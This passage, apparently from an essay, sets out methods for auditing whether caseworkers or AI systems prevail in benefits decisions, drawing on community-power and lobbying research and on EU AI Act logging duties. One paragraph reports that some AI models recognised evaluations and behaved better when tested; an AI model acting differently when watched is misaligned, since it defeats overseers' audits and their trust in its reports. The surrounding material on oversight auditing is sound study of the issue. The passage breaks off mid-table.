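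Statistics Canada advises survey designers to combine frames only when no single one is adequate, and suggests using one frame to assess the completeness of another. The auditor could take 200 case files in which an official mentions the system's recommendation and look for each recommendation in the logs. Finding 180 would suggest that the logs cover about 90% of such cases, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 93%. The check misses any use of AI that neither source records, and a caseworker who uses a private chatbot is unlikely to mention it in the file.

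### What the EU AI Act will make available

The European Union's AI Act will oblige some institutions to keep part of this material, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

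- **2 December 2027** for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include assessing whether people are eligible for public benefits.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.
- **2 August 2030** as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market when the rules began to apply.

Older systems are otherwise exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption applies to a system's type and model, so it also covers copies a vendor sells after the rules begin, if the design is unchanged. A benefits office that installs an existing product in 2027 may therefore have no duty under the Act to keep the product's logs before the summer of 2030.

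Once the duties apply, they will help more with the list of decisions than with the positions. The legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to automatically record, over their lifetime, events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring after sale and monitoring the system in operation. It requires the log to identify the people who verified the results only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A benefits system could apparently comply with a log that shows when it produced each refusal but not who reviewed it or what they decided.

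Institutions have little detailed guidance on filling that gap. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes engineering advice on the Act, notes that the Act does not specify what data to record. Two technical standards on logging, one international and one European, should eventually help. In June, Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported that the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one its enquiry stage. A system that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has formally published for the purpose, is presumed to comply. By October there was only one harmonised standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date.

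A more practical difficulty is that logs may be deleted before the audit. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, institutions that use a high-risk system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. An auditor who arrives in January to study the previous year may therefore find nothing from before July. Drawing the sample every month avoids this. If the logs are on the vendor's servers, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* describes a similar six-month duty for the vendor, but the office would still be wise to secure access in its contract.

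The Act's article on human oversight, as published by the European Commission, says that the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. It does not require them to record their own decision before they see the output, so an office could comply fully and still leave an auditor with no record of independent human positions.

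Two less obvious duties may be more useful for building a frame. Institutions that use an Annex III system to make or assist decisions about people must inform those people. The benefits office therefore has to know which people's claims the system was used on, and its record of the notices is a second list to compare with the logs. Public authorities must also check that a high-risk system is registered in an EU database before they use it. If a vendor concludes that a product in one of the listed areas is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, the vendor must still register it, though the 2026 amendments reduced the details required. This matters for tools that sort claims or draft letters, which vendors may prefer to describe as minor.

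The records must be kept, but legal access to them is limited. Under the amended Act, national bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for documentation, which the authority must obtain from the vendor or the institution if necessary. A university team would probably depend on the office's cooperation or on freedom-of-information law.

An office that wants an audit can write the fields into its next contract without waiting for any of these dates. The fields are the claim number, the software version and threshold, the output and when it appeared, who reviewed it, what that person decided, and, for a random share of claims, what they had decided before seeing the output.

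### Agents that take thousands of steps

A benefits system that scores claims produces one output per claim, so the sampling unit is fairly obvious. An agent that a manager has told to clear a backlog of 500 claims might take 40,000 steps, which include opening folders, searching for payslips, reformatting dates, retrying a failed connection, and closing claims. If each step is a unit, the 500 closures make up 1.25% of the frame, and a sample of 4,000 steps will include about 50 closures and 3,950 steps on which hardly anyone has an opinion.

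Counting each whole task as one decision is too coarse. The manager and the agent agree that the backlog should be cleared, so an auditor would find no disagreement and would miss the forty claims that the agent closed for lack of a signature.

A better unit is the consequential action, a step that commits the institution to something outside the agent's own workspace, such as paying money, sending a letter, closing a claim or deleting a record. The steps that lead up to an action belong to the same unit. If the agent refuses a claim because it misread a payslip, the refusal is the decision and the misreading is part of its history. Auditors can usually identify consequential actions from the permissions each step required, without judging the importance of 40,000 steps one by one.

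The three levels still apply. When the agent decides to treat a missing signature as grounds for closure, it makes a rule decision, and the forty closures that follow are case decisions under that rule. The auditor should list the rule separately, with the manager as its human principal. Agents don't always state such rules, but forty closures with the same recorded reason strongly suggest one. For the remaining actions, it is better to sample a few from each of many tasks, since actions within one task are probably even more alike than one caseworker's decisions.

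A mechanical rule will miss some decisions. For example, an agent might reorder a queue, which changes nothing in any claim but delays some people by weeks. To find such cases, the auditor can draw a random sample from the steps that the rule left out. If a sample of 200 steps contains nothing of consequence, the true share of consequential steps could still be as high as about 1.5%. That would be nearly 600 of 39,500 steps, more than all the closures the auditor started with. A clean sample of about 2,000 would lower the possible number of missed decisions to around 60. A check of that size is practical because a person needs only a few seconds to dismiss a step such as a reformatted date.

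## Disagreements that leave no record

Even a complete list of an institution's decisions doesn't show who wanted something different. An auditor has to learn that from documents or from people, but some disagreements are better recorded or remembered than others. The resulting error is visibility bias, which Domhoff thinks may be the most serious fault in the New Haven study.

### The view from city hall

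Dahl's main informants on redevelopment were Mayor Lee and Edward Logue, the aide who ran the programme. Dahl interviewed them in 1957 and 1958 about events that had begun years earlier. Wolfinger, then Dahl's assistant, also spent a year watching Lee at work. Their access was unusually good, partly because, as *Democracy's Power Structure* points out, Dahl taught at Yale and Lee had been on its staff. The reviewer didn't think this invalidated the findings, but an observer in the mayor's office learns mostly about what happens there. Wolfinger saw that Lee worried constantly about the next election, but he couldn't observe meetings held before he arrived.

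Lee told Dahl that redevelopment in New Haven began in February 1955. Domhoff went through the papers of the Chamber of Commerce, the city's planners and Yale, and found a much earlier start:

- **1941–1943:** Planners working for the city proposed clearing Oak Street, a poor neighbourhood between Yale and its medical school. A telephone company executive chaired the commission that hired them, and the Chamber followed the work closely.
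- **July 1950:** The Chamber wrote to the mayor of the day, urging him to set up an independent redevelopment agency. Lee's version, as he told it to Dahl, was that a political scientist had brought him the idea and that they had drafted the law in Lee's office at Yale.
- **October 1951:** The new agency discussed Oak Street with senior Yale officials, two years before Lee won office.
- **November 1953:** A week after Lee's election, Chamber leaders decided to explain "the entire program" to him. According to their minutes, he agreed with it over lunch.

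Some of the best evidence against Dahl's account was in his own interview transcripts, which he let Domhoff read. Yale's president told Dahl that the Oak Street project would have died without the university's offer to buy land there, because federal rules required a firm private bidder. One official said that nothing happened in town without the support of the First New Haven National Bank, and Dahl's assistant wrote in the notes, "Sounds like a quote from Hunter." Logue described a meeting at the bank, whose directors sent him back to tell Lee that they would support a downtown project only if the city did it "right", meaning on a much larger scale. In the book, Dahl credits Logue with drawing the project's bold boundaries late one night.

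A public defeat can also mislead a researcher. In 1957, Yale lost the auction for land where it had planned to build apartments. Its last bid was $100,000 below the most the winner would have paid. Six months later, in a transcript that Domhoff quotes, Yale's president told Dahl that he didn't care who built the apartments as long as somebody did. He thought Yale had won "two-thirds of the battle" and avoided the headaches.

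The pluralists reasonably answered that plans are easy to make. Dahl knew that people had been making them since the 1940s, but little happened until Lee took office. He attributed the delay to cost, to the lack of a political process that could produce agreement, and to officials who saw more risk than gain. Wolfinger adds that such projects were not easy. At the end of 1963, fourteen years into the federal programme, 29% of cities with 100,000 to 250,000 people had no project under way. According to Domhoff, Douglas Rae, a later Yale scholar, deplored what renewal did to poor residents but still thought that Dahl had correctly described how it unfolded.

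Domhoff replies that the programme took off when it did because Congress changed the law in 1954, Connecticut's highest court ruled on whether renewal was constitutional, and the state agreed to pay for a connecting road. He attributes New Haven's exceptional funding largely to Prescott Bush, a US senator and Yale trustee who sat on the committee that oversaw the programme. Even without New Haven's share, Connecticut had received $132 per resident by 1972, more than any state except Alaska. The mayor of New Haven can hardly have caused that. In one interview, Dahl admitted he didn't understand why Bush had been so helpful.

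The archives are convincing evidence that business leaders and Yale wanted redevelopment early and did not need Lee to persuade them. This damages Dahl's account, because he measured influence largely by who had successfully initiated proposals, and his informants were wrong about who initiated this one. The archives don't show that the Chamber would have succeeded under another mayor. Domhoff accepts that the minutes cannot prove the Chamber caused the programme, and that Lee's team did a great deal to carry it out.

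Domhoff (2007), in *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science*, concludes more broadly that researchers can seldom trust the decisional method without archives or later revelations by participants. Politicians have to claim credit to win elections, and memories drift towards the accepted story, so even agreement among witnesses may be weak evidence. But Stone and Whelan (2009), in *Through A Glass Darkly*, warn that people in local politics often work through tacit understandings that leave few traces in formal documents. An auditor therefore needs both documents and participants' accounts. Lee's and Logue's papers became available about forty years after the events, whereas an office that uses AI can begin keeping the relevant files on the first day.

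### Power that prevents a decision

Some of Dahl's critics thought that power also determines what never comes up for decision, so better records of New Haven's decisions would not have satisfied them. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) call this nondecision-making and define it as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. For example, landlords prevail without a vote if tenants never propose rent control because they expect the council to ignore them.

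One of their examples shows why silence is hard to interpret. An armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt, and he halts. He may be afraid of the gun, or he may be a soldier who believes in obeying sentries and would have stopped for an unarmed one. The sentry has exercised power only in the first case, but an onlooker would see the same thing in both.

They also take up what the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will have a perfect record, but it would be wrong to infer that the president has power over Congress. The same doubt arises about Lee, whose proposals the redevelopment committee never opposed. Bachrach and Baratz had suggested a year earlier that the committee, or the interests behind it, might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would oppose. Wolfinger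 answered that the committee's silence was only one piece of a large body of evidence. He added that by the early 1960s many people in New Haven thought the mayor controlled the committee.

Wolfinger's main objection is practical. Nobody, including the inventors of the idea, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He thinks such research would need data that are hard or impossible to gather, and that even the obtainable data would not support sensible conclusions about who has power. The definition had also become very loose. Wolfinger complains that under one of Bachrach and Baratz's definitions, a decision maker commits a nondecision every time he wins. Their later book on Baltimore counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions.

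Merelman, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, calls this school "neo-elitist" and asks whether any evidence could refute it. Dahl had made the same complaint about older theories of a ruling elite. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, grants that the concept of nondecisions points to some neglected areas, but finds that the study of decisions can meet all its requirements. Debnam also objects that the concept lumps together covert control by particular people and a general bias in how a system works.

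These criticisms are strong when the subject is a whole city, since nobody can find out what residents would have demanded in the 1950s without the Chamber of Commerce. They are weaker for a benefits office, where the auditor can uncover latent disagreements on particular claims by collecting independent judgments. But this method doesn't extend to questions that nobody in the office has thought to ask, such as whether to score claimants for fraud at all, so Wolfinger's doubts still apply to those.

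Debnam's distinction is useful here too. If a manager set up the software to keep certain claims away from a stubborn caseworker, the auditor has found covert control. If the software sends the shortest files to whoever is free, and complicated claims happen to get less attention, no one planned that result, though the claimants may be just as badly off.

### How disagreements with AI disappear

**Filtered options.** A system can remove an option before the decision maker sees it, which is a form of agenda control. In the benefits office, the software might list three ways to help a tenant in arrears but leave out the emergency grant whenever the tenant's income is irregular. A caseworker who would have chosen the grant picks a loan from the list instead. If the system had ranked refusal first, the log shows an override, even though the caseworker was never offered the grant.

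When an AI system filters out options before caseworkers see them, the log overstates how often people prevail. Suppose an office recorded 200 disagreements and caseworkers won 120 of them, or 60%. If the filter hid the caseworker's preferred option on another 100 claims, the AI position prevailed in all of those, and the human win rate falls to 40%. When people control the filter, the log understates how often they prevail. If a manager forbids the software to recommend evicting families, each eviction it would otherwise have recommended is a human win that the log omits.

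Some of the refusals that go out automatically, without human review, are unrecorded AI wins, so an audit of reviewed claims alone overstates how often humans prevail.

A caseworker whose objections keep failing may stop making them. Suppose caseworkers disagree with the system on 100 claims in a year, object every time and win 30. The next year they disagree just as often but object only in the 40 most promising cases, and win 28. Their recorded win rate rises from 30% to 70%, while their success across all 100 disagreements falls to 28%. The recorded rate therefore overstates how often humans prevail, and it rises as staff become discouraged.

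Merelman regards past and present demonstrations of power as the best available guide to what people anticipate, which suggests a way to investigate such claims. If caseworkers fell silent because objecting was useless, the auditor should find a series of earlier objections that failed. Without one, the caseworkers more likely agreed with the system or were too busy to object. Bachrach and Baratz also describe people who give way because they have misread what somebody else wants. A caseworker may believe that the manager punishes overrides when the manager has never thought about them, and that problem is fairly easy to fix.

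**Tuning for approval.** A vendor might train the system on which recommendations caseworkers accept, so that it stops making the ones they would reject. Before the change, caseworkers win 60 of the office's 100 disagreements. The new version drops 50 recommendations that they would have overturned, so they now win 10 of the remaining 50. The human win rate falls from 60% to 20%, even though the system has moved towards the caseworkers and claimants get the same outcomes. The count overstates the AI's share of wins because it leaves out the disagreements that caseworkers would have won.

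The auditor can test for this by running the earlier version of the system on the same files. The auditor also needs to rule out a less benign possibility, that the system learned to present the same refusals more persuasively. In that case, the missing disagreements are ones that people would have won before and now lose.

A caseworker might settle a disagreement with the software outside the log, by telephoning a technician to have a fraud flag removed or by adjusting how a claimant's income is entered until the software recommends a grant. The log then shows agreement, which hides a human win and overstates the AI's share of wins. Bargaining can also hide human losses. A supervisor might let a caseworker grant one claim on the understanding that three doubtful refusals will stand, and the log would show the win but not the three losses. Because the error can run in either direction, the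 auditor can't apply a standard correction and has to find out what people traded.

### Recovering the missing cases

For filtered options, the auditor has to rebuild the list as it stood before the software shortened it.

1. With a technician, the auditor identifies each point where the system drops options, such as an eligibility rule, a minimum score or a screen that displays only the top three.
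2. The auditor reruns a random sample of claims with those filters off, using the original software version.
3. The auditor removes any option that the law or the ministry forbids, and notes who set each of the other filters.
4. An official who has not worked on the claim reads the file and chooses from the full list, in random order and without scores.
5. If the official chooses an option that the software had hidden, the auditor records a latent disagreement.

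A language model that writes its own recommendations may have no stored list of options to restore. In that case, the auditor can ask several officials to write down every option they would consider, then compare their answers with what the model produced over repeated runs. This recovers only the options that somebody thinks of. If the software has offered the same three choices for years, newer staff may not know there was once a fourth, so it helps to include people who worked there before the system arrived.

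Interviews are the best way to find objections that people dropped and bargains they made in private, provided that the auditor doesn't depend on the people in charge, as Dahl did. For one housing team, the auditor might interview six caseworkers, two supervisors, the manager, the technician who maintains the thresholds, someone from the vendor and two tenants' advisers. Each group has a different reason to shade the truth. Managers may exaggerate their control, caseworkers their resistance, and the vendor may prefer to describe every setting as the client's choice.

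It is better to ask staff about particular files than about influence in general, because people tend to answer general questions with speeches. According to Wolfinger, Bachrach and Baratz themselves came to think that direct questions about nondecisions would be of little use, because people may be unaware of them, want to conceal them or be preoccupied with having lost. An auditor could ask, "Which claims last week would you have decided differently if the system hadn't been there?" The auditor should then ask what the person did about each one, who else knew, and whether a message or draft survives. Interviews should take place within a week or two, to avoid the problem in the New Haven study, where memories had drifted over years. The interviewer should not show people the log beforehand, and should assure staff that their managers won't see individual answers.

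Comparing offices can show where to look for unrecorded disagreements. Wolfinger mentions Andrew McFarland's suggestion that comparative analysis might reveal the "nonevents" in a particular place. If caseworkers in one city contest a tenth of refusals to people with irregular incomes and those in another contest none, the second office deserves more interviews. The lack of challenges there may have an innocent cause, such as better software.

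A third technique tests whether reviewers object when they should. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes sending human overseers examples they ought to flag, as Anthropic did when it showed programmers a dangerous command. In the benefits office, the planted case might be a refusal based on counting the same payslip twice.

1. The auditor builds such cases from real past mistakes and gives them to ten officials who have plenty of time and no AI output. A case is fit to use if at least nine of them reject the refusal.
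2. The auditor also prepares sound recommendations that look just as unusual. Without them, a reviewer who objected to everything would get a perfect score.
3. Staff learn in advance that planted cases will appear, but not when. A rate of about one file in 200 should be low enough to keep them from hunting for tests.
4. The software blocks any letter or payment that would result.
5. The auditor follows each objection through to the final decision, and afterwards asks the reviewers who let a case pass whether they had noticed the error.

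The last step separates problems that a single pass rate would combine. Of 200 planted refusals, reviewers might notice the error in 150 and object in 120, and supervisors might correct 72. The office would then have corrected 36% of the errors. Better training in reading files would help with the 50 errors that nobody noticed, but not with the 30 that reviewers noticed and let through or the 48 that supervisors left uncorrected after an objection.

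A commenter on the same post warns that planted cases tend to test failures that are expected and easy to specify. They can also miss institutional causes of failed oversight, such as fear of liability and slow responses to correctly identified problems. Following each objection to its final outcome helps detect slow responses. Fear of liability is harder to reproduce, because reviewers who suspect a test may feel freer to object than they would if a real claimant and budget were involved. The auditor should therefore report planted cases separately from the human win rate.

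### Estimating how many are still missing

No combination of techniques will find every disagreement, but comparing two imperfect sources can indicate how many were missed. The method comes from wildlife counts, in which researchers mark some animals, release them, and check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Say the auditor finds 120 disagreements in the logs and 80 through interviews, with 30 appearing in both. The auditor has found 170 different disagreements in all (120 + 80 − 30). The logs contained 30 of the 80 that people described in interviews, or 37.5%. If the logs contain the same share of all disagreements, the total is 120 divided by 0.375, which is the same as:

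total = (120 × 80) / 30 = 320

About 150 disagreements were therefore missing from both sources. An overlap of 30 is small, so the 95% range for the total is wide, roughly 240 to 390.

The estimate assumes that a disagreement's chance of appearing in the logs is independent of its chance of coming up in an interview, which is rarely true. An angry dispute over an eviction leaves both a written override and a vivid memory, while a doubt someone had late on a Friday leaves neither. Conspicuous cases inflate the overlap between the two sources, making both look more complete than they are.

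An office with 400 disagreements could easily produce the same counts. Suppose 200 of them are conspicuous and 200 are quiet. The logs contain 45% of the conspicuous ones and 15% of the quiet ones, and interviews uncover 30% and 10%, respectively.

| | In the logs | From interviews | In both | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 90 | 60 | 27 | 200 |
| Quiet | 30 | 20 | 3 | 200 |
| All | 120 | 80 | 30 | 400 |

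The combined figures still give an estimate of 320, so the auditor would think that 150 disagreements were missing when the true number is 230. Applying the formula to each row separately gives the right answer, but only if the auditor can tell which cases belong in which row, and an overlap of three is too small to rely on. The estimate also excludes latent disagreements that could not appear in either source, such as those on automatic refusals that nobody opened.

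For these reasons, 320 is usually better treated as a minimum, but it can be too high if the auditor fails to match records of the same case. If wrong claim numbers had caused the auditor to miss six matches, the true overlap would have been 36 and the correct estimate about 267. The estimate would also be too high if some caseworkers didn't mention a disagreement because they had already logged it.

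Knowing how many disagreements are missing doesn't tell us who won them. If caseworkers won 100 of the 170 known disagreements, their win rate across all 320 could be anywhere from 31% to 78%. Repeating the estimate separately for each side's wins narrows this range considerably.

| | In the logs | From interviews | In both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human wins | 80 | 40 | 20 | 160 |
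| AI wins | 40 | 40 | 10 | 160 |

The human win rate would be 67% based on the logs alone. Pooling the two sources lowers it to 59%, and allowing for the missing cases lowers it to 50%. This office's logs therefore have a visibility bias of 17 percentage points in favour of human influence, because staff record the arguments they win more often than the ones they lose.

### When people know about the audit

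Staff who know that disagreements are being counted may create trivial ones. In an office where caseworkers win 30 of 100 disagreements, a nervous manager could encourage them to change the wording of the system's letters. A hundred such changes, all successful, would raise the human win rate to 65% without affecting any claimant. Staff may also hide real overrides if they expect the audit to lead to blame.

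The simplest protection against staged disagreements is to draw part of the sample from the months before the audit was announced. If the human win rate rises sharply after the announcement, mostly on trivial matters, officials are probably staging overrides. Asking officials to commit to a decision before they see the AI's output also makes staging harder, because they don't yet know what they would be overriding.

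AI systems can present a similar difficulty, because a language model may respond to signs that a situation is artificial, such as an implausible name or an oddly tidy set of documents. A fixed formula would treat a test file like any other. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside testers reported that advanced models could often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, and that some wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Some models behaved better when they recognised a test, and in some experiments bad behaviour became more common when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognition. The effect varied between models and tests, and a model that doesn't mention a test may still have detected one.

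If a system defers to people more readily during an audit than in daily work, the auditor will overcount human wins. Scoring outputs from the system's daily work avoids most of this problem. Reruns and planted cases are more prone to it, so they should use real past files, with names changed, in the same software and with the same permissions as live claims.

The auditor can also test directly whether reruns differ from the original outputs. The office takes 500 claims for which it stored the system's original output and runs them again under audit conditions, with the same model version and settings. If the system refused 40% of them in normal use and refuses 31% now, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor should then rely on the stored outputs and not use the reruns until someone finds out what changed.

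## Scoring whose position was adopted

Once the auditor has two independently formed positions, somebody has to decide which one the office adopted. Often this is obvious, as when the caseworker would have granted the claim, the system recommended refusal, and the office paid. But offices also compromise, leave files open for months, or grant a claim and then cancel it. Auditors who handled those cases differently could get different human win rates from the same files, so they need a codebook, a written list of possible outcomes with a rule for recognising each.

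| Code | Decision rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human position adopted | The decision matches the human principal's position, within a tolerance fixed in advance | The caseworker would grant a claim, the system recommends refusal, and the office grants it |
| AI position adopted | The decision matches the AI position, within the same tolerance | The office refuses that claim |
| Compromise | The decision lies between the positions or combines parts of both | The caseworker favours twelve months of support, the system recommends three, and the office approves six |
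| Third option | The office chose something outside both positions and the range between them, and the coder can name it | The caseworker favours a grant, the system recommends a loan, and the office rehouses the tenant |
| Postponed | The office has made no decision by the scoring date | The manager has asked for another medical report, and the file is still open |
| Adopted then reversed | The office adopted one position and replaced that decision before the scoring date | The office grants a claim, then cancels the grant nine days later |
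| Cannot be determined | The evidence doesn't show which other code applies, and the coder can name what is missing | The file refers to a decision letter that nobody can find |

Some files fit more than one rule, so coders should always check, in this order, whether the evidence shows what happened, whether the office has decided, and whether it later changed the decision. They should then compare the decision with the two positions. They record what the office did, not why, because a position can prevail even if its holder had no influence.

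Compromises and third options count toward the total number of disagreements but not as a win for either side. If humans win 45 of an office's 100 disagreements, the AI wins 35 and neither wins 20, the human win rate is 45%.

Postponing a decision usually favors one side. While a tenant's claim stays open, the tenant has no money, just as if the office had refused it. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* (Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall, 2014) covers 112 policy issues in European Union legislation, eight of which had no outcome yet. Officials confirmed that three would end in withdrawal, so the researchers scored those as if the existing rules had prevailed. They gave the other five no score, although failure seemed likely. An auditor could likewise score an open file at its default outcome only when the office confirms that it will never decide.

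### The date of scoring

If an override is later undone, the case counts as a human win on one date and an AI win on another. Suppose caseworkers win 60 of 100 disagreements on the day of the decision. Over the next 90 days, an overnight recalculation restores the system's refusal in 18 of those cases, and claimants win appeals in 4 of the 40 cases where the system's refusal stood. The human win rate falls from 60% to 46%. Both figures are correct, and the drop shows that the office often fails to carry out its caseworkers' decisions.

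*The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) distinguishes two meanings of "political outcome": the official position that public authorities take and the implementation of that policy. In the benefits office, these correspond to approving a grant and paying it. The auditor should score both, and use the position in force after a fixed interval for the main result. The "adopted then reversed" code preserves the history of cases that changed.

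The interval between decision and scoring has to be the same for every case. If the auditor scored a whole year's decisions on 31 December, the office would have had eleven months to reverse a grant from January and only a few weeks for one from December. Caseworkers would then seem to gain influence towards the end of the year, even if nothing had changed.

Some reversals come too late to undo a decision's main effect. In these cases, coders should score the original decision and note the later reversal. For example, a refusal might lead to a tenant's eviction in the third week, and the office might reverse the refusal in the tenth. The 90-day score would then be a human win, even though the tenant had already lost the home.

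### Outcomes on a scale

For sums of money and other quantities, "compromise" discards useful information. The human share keeps it:

human share = (outcome − AI position) / (human position − AI position)

Suppose the caseworker favours a grant of £10,000, the AI system recommends £4,000, and the office pays £5,500. The payment is £1,500 above the system's recommendation, and the two positions are £6,000 apart, so the human share is 25%.

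The subtraction should keep its sign. If the office had paid £2,500, the outcome would also be £1,500 from the AI position, but in the direction away from the caseworker's position, so the human share would be −25%. Shares below 0% or above 100% are third options, and the auditor should list them separately so that they don't distort the average.

The average human share also measures something different from the human win rate. If an office settles every disagreement at the midpoint between the two positions, the average share is 50% and the human win rate is 0%. If each side gets its way completely in half the cases, both figures are 50%. An auditor who published only the average share would make these two offices look identical.

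A very small gap between the two positions can produce an extreme score. If the human proposes £5,000, the AI proposes £4,900 and the office rounds its payment up to £5,100, the human share is 200%. The minimum gap that counts as a disagreement should be large enough to exclude such cases.

Exaggeration is harder to deal with. Dür and De Bièvre point out that people in a bargaining game have reason to overstate their demands, so an outcome far from what they asked for may still satisfy them. A caseworker who expects the office to split the difference might enter £16,000 when £10,000 would be enough. The same payment of £5,500 then gives a human share of 12.5%. Asking a second official to value some of the files independently would help show whether caseworkers are inflating their figures.

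The human share also ignores where things stood before. The tenant may have been receiving £4,000 already, in which case the caseworker secured an increase of £1,500. Or the tenant may have been receiving £10,000, in which case the caseworker failed to prevent a cut of £4,500. The share is 25% either way. Researchers on lobbying call the result that would follow without a new decision the reversion point, and some of them measure success by how much closer the outcome is to an actor's position than the reversion point was:

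gain = |human position − reversion point| − |human position − outcome|

This gives +£1,500 for the increase and −£4,500 for the cut. *Measuring lobbying success spatially* compares several such measures and finds that accounting for the reversion point changes who appears successful. The formula can matter too. In that paper, scores that expressed improvement as a fraction had a correlation of only 0.54 with scores that expressed it as a difference. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results, and record the reversion point so that others can try an alternative.

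### Distance in research on lobbying

*Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) reviews the wider approach, which political scientists call preference attainment. Researchers establish what each group ideally wanted, then treat closeness to the final policy as a sign of influence. The approach can detect influence even when all the lobbying was secret, because it needs only the positions and the result. This also helps auditors, since a supervisor and a technician may settle a disputed claim by telephone.

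Placing positions on a scale takes some judgment when they aren't sums of money. For Bernhagen, Dür and Marshall's *Information or Context*, European Commission officials placed each lobby group between 0 and 100 on every issue, with higher numbers for more regulation. The researchers checked 263 of these placements against the groups' written submissions, after simplifying the positions to three points (0, 50 and 100). Agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). The check shows that officials knew roughly where each group stood, but not whether a placement of 65 differed from one of 75.

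When a scale is that rough, paired comparison may be safer. As Dür describes it, the researcher asks only which of two actors was closer to the outcome, and gives each half a point if they were equally close. With an outcome of £5,500 the system's recommendation is closer, and with £7,000 the two tie. The method discards the size of the difference, which a rough scale can't measure reliably.

Decisions with several dimensions pose a more serious problem. Suppose the caseworker favours £10,000, paid at once, with no home visit, while the system recommends £4,000, paid in monthly instalments, with a visit. The office pays £5,500 at once, after a visit. The human shares are 25% for the amount, 100% for the timing and 0% for the visit. Their average is about 42%, but it gives the visit the same weight as the £6,000 gap between the two amounts, which nothing justifies. If the caseworker cared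 almost entirely about the amount, 42% greatly overstates how far their position was adopted.

Dür notes that a group may get what it needs on one part of a law and lose on the rest, so researchers have to split decisions into very specific issues. Finer splits make it harder to find out what everyone wanted on each issue. The officials interviewed for *Information or Context* identified 112 issues in 70 proposals, or 1.6 per proposal, which suggests that most decisions don't need many dimensions. The benefits office could score only the dimensions on which both sides had a position beforehand, and report each one separately. The three results should still count as one claim when the office calculates the margin of error.

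### Satisfaction as a score

Another way around the problem is to ask the participants how they feel about the result. Schumaker did this in the Lawrence study. Participants rated their satisfaction with each outcome on a five-point scale, from 0 for "highly dissatisfied" to 100 for "highly satisfied". Schumaker then averaged the ratings for supporters and opponents of the proposed change and combined them:

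policy change = (100 + mean supporter satisfaction − mean opponent satisfaction) ÷ 2

If supporters' satisfaction averages 75 and opponents' averages 25, the score is (100 + 75 − 25) ÷ 2, or 75. A parking lot that the city built despite objections scored 100, which requires every supporter to be highly satisfied and every opponent highly dissatisfied. An attempt to remove the city manager scored 7.5. He kept his job but faced more frequent reviews. A score of 7.5 means that his defenders were on average 85 points more satisfied than his critics.

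The formula lets participants weigh the parts of a decision for themselves, so nobody has to convert a home visit and a sum of money to a common scale. However, it measures only the balance between the sides, so a settlement that everyone likes (75 and 75) scores 50, the same as one that everyone resents (25 and 25). Satisfaction also depends on expectations, so a caseworker who has lost twenty disputes in a row may be delighted with £5,500.

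When one party is an AI system, half of the formula has no clear meaning. A system that only outputs fraud scores can't produce a satisfaction rating. A language model will produce one if asked, but the rating could change with the wording of the request or the user's apparent opinion, and it would not show whether the outcome was good or bad for the system.

Substituting a number for the system's satisfaction doesn't help. If the auditor enters a neutral 50, the formula becomes 25 plus half the caseworker's satisfaction, so the score stays between 25 and 75 even when one side gets everything. If the auditor instead assumes that the system's satisfaction is 100 minus the caseworker's, the formula reduces to the caseworker's satisfaction.

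Auditors can still use officials' ratings to check the codebook. If caseworkers give an average rating of 10 to outcomes that coders call compromises, the coders may be counting token concessions as compromises.

### Making the coding reliable

A code is of little use if another careful reader would have chosen a different one. Detailed written rules can improve agreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts according to whether they concerned an adversary's domestic politics, and their agreement (alpha) was about 0.27. They then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. When they relabelled the same texts, alpha rose to 0.64.

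Training coders can make a codebook look more reliable than it is. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss a scheme for coding how politicians claim credit for European summits. The original team reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders who had only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had apparently agreed on some rules in discussion without adding them to the codebook. An auditor can test for this by giving the benefits office's codebook and fifty files to someone who did not attend the training.

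Leftover categories need particular care. Tai and Li had a language model sort reports of political violence into twelve types, and it did worst on "Other". Its F1 score there, which combines the share of its "Other" labels that were right with the share of true "Other" cases it found, was 0.40 out of 1. They recommend defining a category by what belongs in it where possible. Coders in the benefits office must therefore name the option before using "third option", and name the missing evidence before using "cannot be determined".

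Two people should code each file separately, without discussing it and without knowing which position was the AI's. A coder who already believes that the software runs the office may resolve doubtful cases in its favour, and a loyal member of staff may do the opposite. To prevent this:

1. An assistant labels the two positions A and B in random order, and removes the system's name and any scores from the file.
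2. Each coder records whether the office adopted A, adopted B or did something else.
3. Each coder guesses which position came from the AI.
4. The assistant translates A and B back into "human" and "AI" after both coders have finished.
5. A third person settles the disagreements, and the auditor keeps the original codes.

If coders correctly guess which position was the AI's about half the time, the concealment probably worked. It won't always work, since an AI recommendation may have a recognisable style, so the auditor should report how often coders guessed correctly.

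The share of files on which coders agree can be misleading. Suppose two coders sort 200 disagreements into human and AI wins.

| | Coder 2: human | Coder 2: AI | Total |
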